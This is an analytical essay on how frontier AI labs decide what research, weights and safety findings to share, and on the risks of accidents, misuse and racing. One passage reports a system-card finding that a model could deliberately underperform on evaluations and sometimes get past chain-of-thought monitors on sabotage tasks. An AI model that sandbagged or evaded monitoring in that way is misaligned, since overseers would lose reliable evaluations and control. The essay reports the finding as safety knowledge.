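# Information-sharing policies at frontier AI labs and the risks of accident, misuse and racing

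## Kinds of information, recipients and risk

An AI lab's information-sharing policy sets out who receives what technical information, when and in what form, and how the lab keeps information secret. Such policies matter most at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of these labs finds a way to train a model of a given ability at half the usual cost, it can publish the method in full, or say nothing and spend the savings on a stronger model. It can also announce the result without the method, brief a government, tell a few competitors in confidence, or wait a year before publishing.

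If a lab publishes a paper explaining how it halved its costs, university researchers could afford safety experiments that were previously too expensive. A careless competitor could use the same paper to train a model that it cannot control, and a criminal group could build a hacking tool that it could not have afforded before. If the lab announces only that its costs have halved, rivals still learn that they have fallen behind, and they may shorten their own testing to catch up.

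For years, AI labs usually published their research. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish code and to share any patents with the world, and that it released its first language model, GPT-1, for anyone to download. This practice weakened in 2023. That year, Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* that Google had changed its policy on releasing AI studies, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

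### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers commonly split the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for instance by spreading fabricated video to disrupt an election. Accident risk concerns systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this split focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed, and leaves out the competition and incentives that made the harm likely. They compared it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

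Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure.

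*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review written for AI labs by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, adopts the three categories but narrows two of them. It defines accident risk as the risk that a lab builds a powerful system without knowing how to control it, and that the system then does catastrophic harm. It defines a structural risk factor as a feature of the environment, such as competitive pressure, that makes accidents or misuse more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also included in structural risk harms that occur without any AI system malfunctioning or being misused. In one of their scenarios, AI helps states track each other's missiles and submarines, each state fears losing its ability to retaliate, and one of them escalates first in a crisis. The narrower definition of structural risk suits a study of labs' decisions, but it leaves out such harms.

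The categories of risk can also worsen one another. Wasil and colleagues describe a loop in which careful labs cut back on safety to keep up with careless ones, average caution falls, and the pressure on everyone grows. Something similar appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and some of the new wording makes a pause depend on what competitors do. The influence also runs the other way, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that if AI strengthens cyberattack more than defence, states feel more pressure to break into each other's networks first.

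Negligence is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. One participant in the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended catastrophes between the two, because nobody wanted the harm but somebody deserves blame. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling a deployed technology's failure an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. When a lab decides what to share, the cause of a potential harm matters more than its label, because keeping a model away from criminals does nothing about the lab's own carelessness, and publishing a safety method does little to stop someone who wants to do harm.

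### What a lab holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, so giving them away is the most complete form of sharing, and a thief who copies them gets nearly everything. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. Eleven of these policies included measures to secure weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

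An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes models more capable or cheaper to train, like the discovery in the opening example. It is harder to guard than a set of weights because it is small enough for an employee to remember. A real example is the 2022 Chinchilla paper, in which DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models, but they do not measure this effect.

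Capability information covers what a model can do or how far along a developer is, but not the method behind it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it gave the public only a chat service, yet Wasil and colleagues count the launch among the events that appear to have sped up the field and fed hype. Competitors can redirect their budgets when they learn that something is possible and popular.

Safety knowledge consists of methods and findings that help developers make or test systems so that they cause less harm. Some labs, for example, watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade such monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. (A system card is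 the document a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.) This finding is safety knowledge that any lab relying on similar monitors has reason to want, but it is also capability information, since it describes something the model can do.

The remaining kind is threat and incident information, which covers who is trying to abuse a model, how, and what has already gone wrong. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted.

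A single release often shares several kinds of information at once. According to Wasil and colleagues, OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 created publicity, revealed algorithmic insights and contributed to the spread of open-source tools, all of which probably helped others build similar models sooner. A lab that considers only whether to release a model can overlook two of these effects.

### Recipients and forms of release

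A lab that publishes information cannot keep it from careless readers, but sharing it with a narrower audience gives the lab some choice over who receives it. Rival labs can use technical information fastest, for good or bad purposes, and they do exchange some of it. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. Vetted outside researchers can check a lab's conclusions without building a competing product. For example, Anthropic reported that METR's testing of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models agreed with its own assessment. Governments, unlike rival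 labs and outside researchers, can compel a company to act, but some of them might also want the technology for their own armed forces or police.

The number of people who receive information matters as well as who they are. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, independently of one another. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 39% for 100 people and 92% for 500. (Wasil and colleagues print 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks.) Real employees do not act independently, and one recruiter or spy can reach many of them, but the calculation explains why some labs restrict information even among their own staff.

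A lab also chooses how to share information, and the simplest option is to delay publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former lab employees who say that labs embargo some safety work for long periods and never publish other work, partly for public-relations reasons. This evidence is anecdotal, and lack of time or fear of helping attackers could explain much of the delay and non-publication.

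Redaction means publishing a finding without the dangerous or valuable part. Wasil and colleagues take their clearest example from biology. Scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin in 2012 left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but shared the sequence with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. OpenAI also redacted when it described GPT-4 in 2023, omitting the model's size, hardware, data and training method and citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI, unlike the biologists, had something obvious to gain from withholding information, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason influenced its decision.

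Staged release means releasing a model or finding in steps, so that the developer can observe the effects of each step before taking the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with a small version and releasing larger ones over nine months while it updated its assessment of the risks. The method depends on harms appearing with the smaller version, and early enough to inform the decision to release a larger one.

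Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights, so the developer can limit what they do with it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had leapt, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Later Anthropic models come in two forms. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the two are the same model, except that Fable, the public version, has added classifiers that screen users' requests. Structured access can also address risks other than misuse. The Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had also added safeguards around the development of frontier language models because it worried about accelerating AI progress as a whole.

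Confidential exchange sends information to named recipients under an agreement not to pass it on, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum do.

A lab can later publish a paper it has withheld, but it cannot undo publication. Wasil and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a reason for caution under deep uncertainty. The argument is stronger for weights and training methods than for threat and incident information, because a warning delayed by six months may come after the harm.

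### Openness in 2026

Labs can release many kinds of information in many ways, so it makes little sense to call a lab open or closed without saying about what. OpenAI and Google sell proprietary models but give away the weights of others, gpt-oss and Gemma. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from data sources to effects on the economy. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release weights, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models were also open-weight at the time, averaged 30. That was below the average of 36 for the index's middle group, which includes closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

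| Developer and model | Open | Closed or thinly described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Safety tests, at length | Weights; detail on data and training | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Safety tests, at length | Weights; parameter count, architecture, training data and methods | *Behold Mythos!* |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, flagship models (2025) | Weights | Much of the rest: average score 30 out of 100 | Wan and colleagues |
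| IBM, flagship model (2025) | Weights and nearly everything the index covers: 95 out of 100 | Little | Wan and colleagues |

In 2026, the leading labs publish long reports on what their models can do and how they tested them for danger. They keep the weights of their strongest models private. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that the developers of several of the largest systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration.

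Legal disclosure requirements have done little to change this. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers data and training in three short paragraphs. The European Union's AI Act requires a separate summary of training data, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mostly gives the broad ranges provided on the official form: more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The summary would be of little help to a competitor trying to build a model like Astra or to a safety researcher trying to trace Astra's faults to their source.

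Disclosure also seems to be shrinking. The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published, which is stronger evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

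### The argument for withholding

Wasil and colleagues argue that stricter information-sharing policies can reduce the risks of accident, misuse and racing. On accidents, they argue that the world is safest if a careful group is the first to build AI of human-level generality. Even if 90% of the groups trying are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy a dangerous model, so sharing research with everyone favours careless groups. Withholding it lengthens the careful labs' lead and gives them time for safety work. On misuse, withholding weights and training details keeps them from criminals and authoritarian governments. On racing, withholding research limits hype and the number of competitors. Twenty labs all within three months of the leader will feel more pressure to cut corners than a few labs that trust each other to be careful. To put this into practice, Wasil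 and colleagues propose a review board, a questionnaire and a system of delayed publication. They concede that secrecy can shut out safety researchers who would have found flaws, and that it can clash with a lab's commercial interests, because papers and releases attract investors and talented staff. It can also delay the benefits of AI, though they expect this effect to be small and think a delay would partly help by leaving more time for safety research. They also accept that the argument on racing relies on the leading labs being relatively responsible, and that concentrating power in a few firms could otherwise be undesirable.

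The evidence on that last condition is mixed. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel therefore judged the leading labs more careful than those behind them, as the argument requires. But none of the three leaders scored above D+ for preparing against existential risk, and the case for giving them more time assumes they would use it for that preparation.

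## Accident risk: withholding research from less careful developers

The argument by Wasil and colleagues that withholding research reduces accident risk needs five premises:

1. The risk of a catastrophic accident depends heavily on how careful the first developer of very powerful AI is, or on the caution of the least careful developer able to build it.
2. Published capability research helps less careful developers catch up.
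3. Withholding that research preserves a careful leader's lead.
4. The leader spends the lead on safety.
5. The loss to outside safety research is smaller than the gain.

The argument for withholding research from less careful developers depends on the lab both keeping the research secret and using the time it gains to reduce accident risk. A lab could, for instance, keep its secrets but spend the extra year training a larger model.

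### How much a developer's caution matters

Caution matters most if controlling a very powerful AI system is difficult but possible. If control is easy, even a careless lab will manage it, and if nobody knows how to do it, even a careful lab will fail unless it decides not to build the system. Wasil and colleagues consider the middle case. Their careful lab has tools to detect and remove deception in its models, and before deploying them widely, it tests them in the settings where they are most likely to misbehave.

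The case for withholding research also depends on whether the developer of the first very powerful system could use it to stop others from building dangerous ones. If so, that developer's caution is decisive. Otherwise, less careful labs will build such systems later, and secrecy only postpones the accident. The delay is still useful if the leading lab spends it on safety methods that the others will adopt, or if governments use it to write and enforce rules.

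Contrary to the first premise, some people think the world would be safer with many AI systems of similar ability, because the others could contain any one that escaped control. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early academic analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found this a weak argument for openness. He argued that competing AI systems would not necessarily stay under human control or serve human interests, just as competition among humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet. Labs that use the same published code may also build the same flaw into all their systems, which would then fail together.

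A harder problem is deciding which labs are careful, since the labs applying the argument usually judge themselves. Bostrom remarks that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are. A careless leading lab could therefore justify secrecy in the same way as a careful one. But if the leader is careless, the argument would favour publication, because publishing its methods would help more careful labs catch up.

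### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every lab were equally careful, more labs would mean a higher chance that one of them made a serious mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when each of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone and will do so if it judges that the step would do good. Their estimates contain errors, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the step is taken too often.

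Suppose ten labs could each release the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it, even though none of them is reckless or selfish. In general, with *N* labs and an error rate of *p*, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At the same 10% error rate, it is 41% for five labs and 88% for twenty.

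Bostrom and colleagues model each actor's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

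A sensible bidder corrects for this by bidding less, and a lab could likewise demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, the step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone examines it. If two actors share the decision, each should then act only if it estimates the step's value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Labs could also decide together. If the ten labs in the example needed a majority vote to release the finding, at least six would have to be wrong, and the probability of that is about 1 in 7,000. American microbiologists made a collective decision in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year.

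These figures depend on the labs making independent errors. Labs that rely on the same flawed safety test will tend to make the same errors. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many labs there were, and a vote would not lower it.

By the same arithmetic, one lab's mistake can also block a good decision. If a joint pause needs the consent of all ten labs, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as part of the unilateralist's curse.

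Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that more deference would make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. That qualification matters for AI labs, which have commercial reasons to keep training methods secret and to release products. A norm against acting alone would therefore probably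 change fewer decisions about publishing methods than about releasing models.

Wasil and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" to warn that the least careful developers may be the most likely to press ahead, whereas the original curse arises among equally careful actors. If nine labs each have a 1% chance of deploying a dangerous system and a tenth has a 50% chance, the risk that at least one does so is 54%. Keeping the careless lab from building the system at all cuts that risk to 9%. If all ten labs have a 10% chance, excluding one lowers the risk only from 65% to 61%. Withholding research from careless developers is thus a good remedy for the problem that Wasil and colleagues describe, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes by careful labs. Consultation is the better remedy for those mistakes, though a reckless lab could ignore a vote.

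### Catching up and keeping a lead

Bostrom's 2017 paper gives the reasoning behind the second and third premises. He defines openness as promptly releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He thinks its short-term effects are mostly good, since more people can use existing techniques at little cost and the economic benefits spread. The effects are less certain over a somewhat longer period. One lab's decision to publish more would probably speed up progress, but a rule requiring all developers to publish could reduce their incentive to invest in research.

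Bostrom worries more about the long-term effects of openness, mainly its effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the leader at the end of the race. He expects openness to speed up progress only modestly. Still, faster progress would leave less time to prepare, and extra openness would probably speed up other AI research more than safety research, which is already fairly open. Some people might accept this for the sake of those alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year and might otherwise have lived to benefit from advanced AI.

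He illustrates the value of a private stock of ideas with a model he admits is too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building a powerful AI takes five key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of them in a given period. The researcher's chance of finding all five is 1 in 100,000. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 12% chance of finding all five. If someone publishes four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance of success rises to 10% and the team's to 65%. Publication helps both, but the team goes from being about 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher to less than seven times as likely.

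The strongest objection to the second premise is that the model leaves out computing power. A small, careless group that reads every paper still cannot train a frontier model if it cannot afford the chips. The objection applies less to large companies and states, which can buy chips but may lack the method. It is also weaker when the published method makes training cheaper.

Bostrom argues for preserving a lead because some safety work may be impossible until the system is nearly finished. In his example, designing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A lab that is nine months ahead can do this and still be first, but a lab that is two months ahead cannot, even if secrecy adds three months to its lead. With a five-month lead, the lab might do five months of useful safety work, or it might decide that the race is lost anyway and do none. A lead would also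 let a lab accept a safer system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe rival.

The objection to the third premise is that secrecy may not hold. Competitors can rediscover a method, hire people who know it or steal it, so a lab may give up the benefits of publication for a lead of only a few more weeks. Bostrom points out that if the dangerous stage is far off, findings withheld today would probably have spread by then anyway, so withholding them would protect nobody. He therefore thinks openness is less risky early on. By the same reasoning, the case for secrecy becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful.

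### What leading labs do when they are ahead

Labs spend money and effort on safety when they can do so without losing their position. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards on models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Explaining a later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed to do this alone and at reasonable cost, and that its own rules had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. The fourth premise also requires a leader to be willing to slow down.

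Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, implied that the company would stop training or deploying models if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) points out that the policy always allowed exceptions. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

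In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

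Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on that post objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such pledges to work mainly by building support for regulation. If so, the pledges were never good evidence that a lab would use its lead to wait.

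Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains a promise very close to the fourth premise. The company promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believed that it had a significant lead.

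Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this position. Secrecy elsewhere in the industry makes this more likely, because a careful leader cannot know that it has time to wait if competitors hide how far along they are. Keeping training methods secret may lengthen a lead, but the leader may not be able to use that lead without knowing its competitors' capabilities.

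Anthropic slowed down somewhat later in 2026. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that the company was taking on its own. It had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and might lengthen this delay over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco,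 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The release pause is the weakest evidence for the fourth premise, because a lab can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. The delay to pre-training and the 14-day wait are better evidence, since both slow development itself. They show that a leading lab will voluntarily give up some time, which many critics had doubted in February. But two weeks is short compared with the six months in Bostrom's example, and these are the decisions of one company. OpenAI supported the call for guardrails, which is easier than delaying a model. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the premise, in which a leader may wait for weeks or a few months, but it does not show that a lab would use a year's lead mainly for safety.

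### The cost to outside safety research

Wasil and colleagues do not estimate how much secrecy would reduce safety research by outsiders. Bostrom first gives an argument that the harm from this loss would be small. Outsiders who cannot see a system can make it neither safer nor more powerful, so secrecy might slow both kinds of work equally.

Bostrom then gives two reasons to think that safety suffers more. First, developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether a system performs well, but much less on whether it is safe. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, which makes outsiders' criticism of it more valuable. Second, outsiders may care more about the public good than a company's own staff, who have private reasons to improve its products. He adds that an unusually altruistic lab could be an exception, since less conscientious outsiders might dilute its work,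 but almost every lab will be tempted to claim that it qualifies.

The fifth premise is therefore doubtful if a lab withholds everything, but more plausible if it withholds only what makes models more capable. Bostrom's conclusions about long-term effects also depend on what a lab discloses.

| What a lab discloses | Benefit Bostrom expects | Danger Bostrom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Outsiders can study advanced systems; a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits | A closer race, in which the leader cannot afford to pause |
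| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Developers learn how to control their systems, and outsiders can contribute | Small, unless the disclosure reveals much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and society can prepare | Possibly a more intense race |
| Goals, plans and governance | More trust between competitors | Little |

He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds. That condition is hard to meet because outsiders often need the model itself to test a safety method properly. A lab can let vetted researchers use the model without publishing how it trained it, which preserves much of their contribution. But the lab then chooses its own critics, and may leave out those who would have found the most problems. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much to share. Krakovna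 (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted this disagreement and thought that many people were right to fear the concentration of power that secrecy could bring.

### When waiting closes options

A lab that is unsure about the five premises might still prefer to withhold research, because it can publish later but cannot undo publication. In 1939, for example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take back the disclosure.

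The advantage of waiting to publish depends on what the lab learns in the meantime and how much of the benefit remains. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 2 units on average. If the lab could learn which case is true by studying the finding for a year, it could then publish only a beneficial finding. Waiting would be better as long as more than half of the benefit remained after that year. A warning about a flaw in a widely used model would probably lose more of its benefit than that. If the lab would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only postpone the same decision.

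Delay can remove options in other ways. If a competitor publishes the same method first, the lab loses the chance to release it together with a safeguard. A safety technique that is released late may be hard to add to systems that other developers have already designed. A lab that pauses development, rather than only withholding a paper, may permanently lose its lead, along with its influence over what happens next.

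Habits of secrecy and openness can also become hard to change. Bostrom suggests that early openness might create a norm, or commitments that labs cannot easily abandon, which could reduce the pressure to race if competitors expect to share the benefits whoever wins. A lab that starts open but reserves the right to close later loses this advantage, because its competitors have no reason to count on it staying open. But Bostrom allows that moving from closed to open may be easier than the reverse, which would favour starting closed.

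## How long withheld research stays out of rivals' hands

A lab that withholds a method keeps its lead only until rivals learn the method some other way. They can discover it themselves, hire someone who knows it, learn it from a leak, steal it, or copy its results by distillation. Just learning that something works can be enough to start them looking for the method.

Closing one of these routes gains a lab little time while the others stay open. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month a rival has a 5% chance of rediscovering a method, a 2% chance of hiring someone who brings it along and a 3% chance of stealing it, all independent of one another. The chance that the rival still lacks the method after a month is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 90%, and after seven months the rival will more likely than not have it. If the lab stopped theft completely, it would take ten months to reach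 that point.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and kept its weights private. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread, drawing on public sources and consultations with about 30 experts. It estimates that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so for a year the public could not see that another lab had caught up. Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3's publication. It was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and the first equally good model whose weights many outside researchers could obtain.

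The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the cost of computing power. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. Two years later, Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, largely because chips had improved. The next biggest obstacle was a shortage of experienced engineers. Algorithmic insights were not a serious obstacle, since developers had published most of them, and all nine developers disclosed their model's architecture and details of its training. It therefore took 23 months to copy a model whose weights were private but whose method was largely public, and it might have taken longer if the method had been fully withheld.

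Withholding details slowed small groups more than rich ones. Cottier thought the lack of free training software delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, by about two months, but Meta by only two weeks. Publishing all of a model's training settings saved about 8% of the computing cost of copying it. If the careless developers Wasil and colleagues worry about are large companies, keeping such details secret would hardly delay them.

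Cottier judges that publicity about what GPT-3 could do accelerated the spread of similar models more than anything else. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build one, but they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably models improved as they grew. Even if OpenAI had withheld many more technical details, the publicity would still have given its best-funded rivals the knowledge they lacked.

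Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scale behind it, nobody else would have discovered either one for about six months. His 90% range was one to 18 months. A delay of 18 months might have been valuable for safety, but one month would have made little difference.

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months longer than it needed to prepare it, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months longer than necessary. Both labs seem to have acted partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes the delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not calculate by how much.

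DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper made training cheaper by showing that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier estimated that this finding cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third, which at 2020 prices would be a drop from $12 million to $4 million. Cost had kept most developers out, so publishing the finding lowered the main barrier to entry. Cottier did not count how many developers entered the field as a result.

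He also left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part in these cases. He cautions that many of his figures are rough and come from a few similar models.

### Staff, leaks and theft

The leading labs now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2022, which makes the people who know those methods more valuable to rivals. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they did not need a paper to build something similar. Employees who leave a lab still remember which experiments failed, even if their contracts forbid them to take files or reveal trade secrets.

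A few experienced people may be enough to replicate a withheld model. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 with about four people who had a combined two years' experience training large language models. Today's frontier models take far larger teams and budgets, but a competitor that hires one experienced engineer can still avoid months of mistakes.

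Information can also leak from people a lab has trusted with it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. Wasil and colleagues give an example in which each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then 39% among 100 people, passes 50% at 139, and reaches 92% at 500. The example does not specify a time period, but the risk grows the longer a secret must be kept. If 0.5% is each person's chance of leaking in a single year, 100 people have a 78% chance of at least one leak within three years.

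These figures assume that people leak independently, which overstates the risk when leaks have shared causes, such as poor security or low morale. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's security is good and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, and a 10% chance that it is poor and each person has a 4.1% chance. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance of at least one leak falls to 18% among 100 people and 45% among 500.

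The calculation can also overstate the benefit of telling fewer people. In this example, if security is poor, cutting the number of people who know the secret from 500 to 100 lowers the chance of a leak only from nearly 100% to 98%. An intruder can copy a shared folder without any employee talking. The calculation also treats all leaks as equal, whether someone accidentally reveals that a method exists or hands over the code.

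Some companies limit what their own staff know. Wasil and colleagues describe an AI lab that sorts information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a defined group; and public. Staff learn only what their work requires. Under such rules, researchers may unknowingly repeat each other's failed experiments, and a safety team may not hear of a dangerous method until it is in use.

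There is little public evidence about how often competitors or states steal AI secrets, since victims may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect evidence from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at the same time. These results suggest that people in such positions would be tempted to steal, but the game's rules determine how easily players succeed.

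### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights or learning how its developer trained it. The rival sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own "student" model to give similar ones. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can also learn from that. A company that wants a better programming model could collect 100,000 worked solutions this way instead of paying programmers to write them. The company still needs computing power and a reasonably capable model to start from, and the student improves mainly at the kinds of tasks the questions covered.

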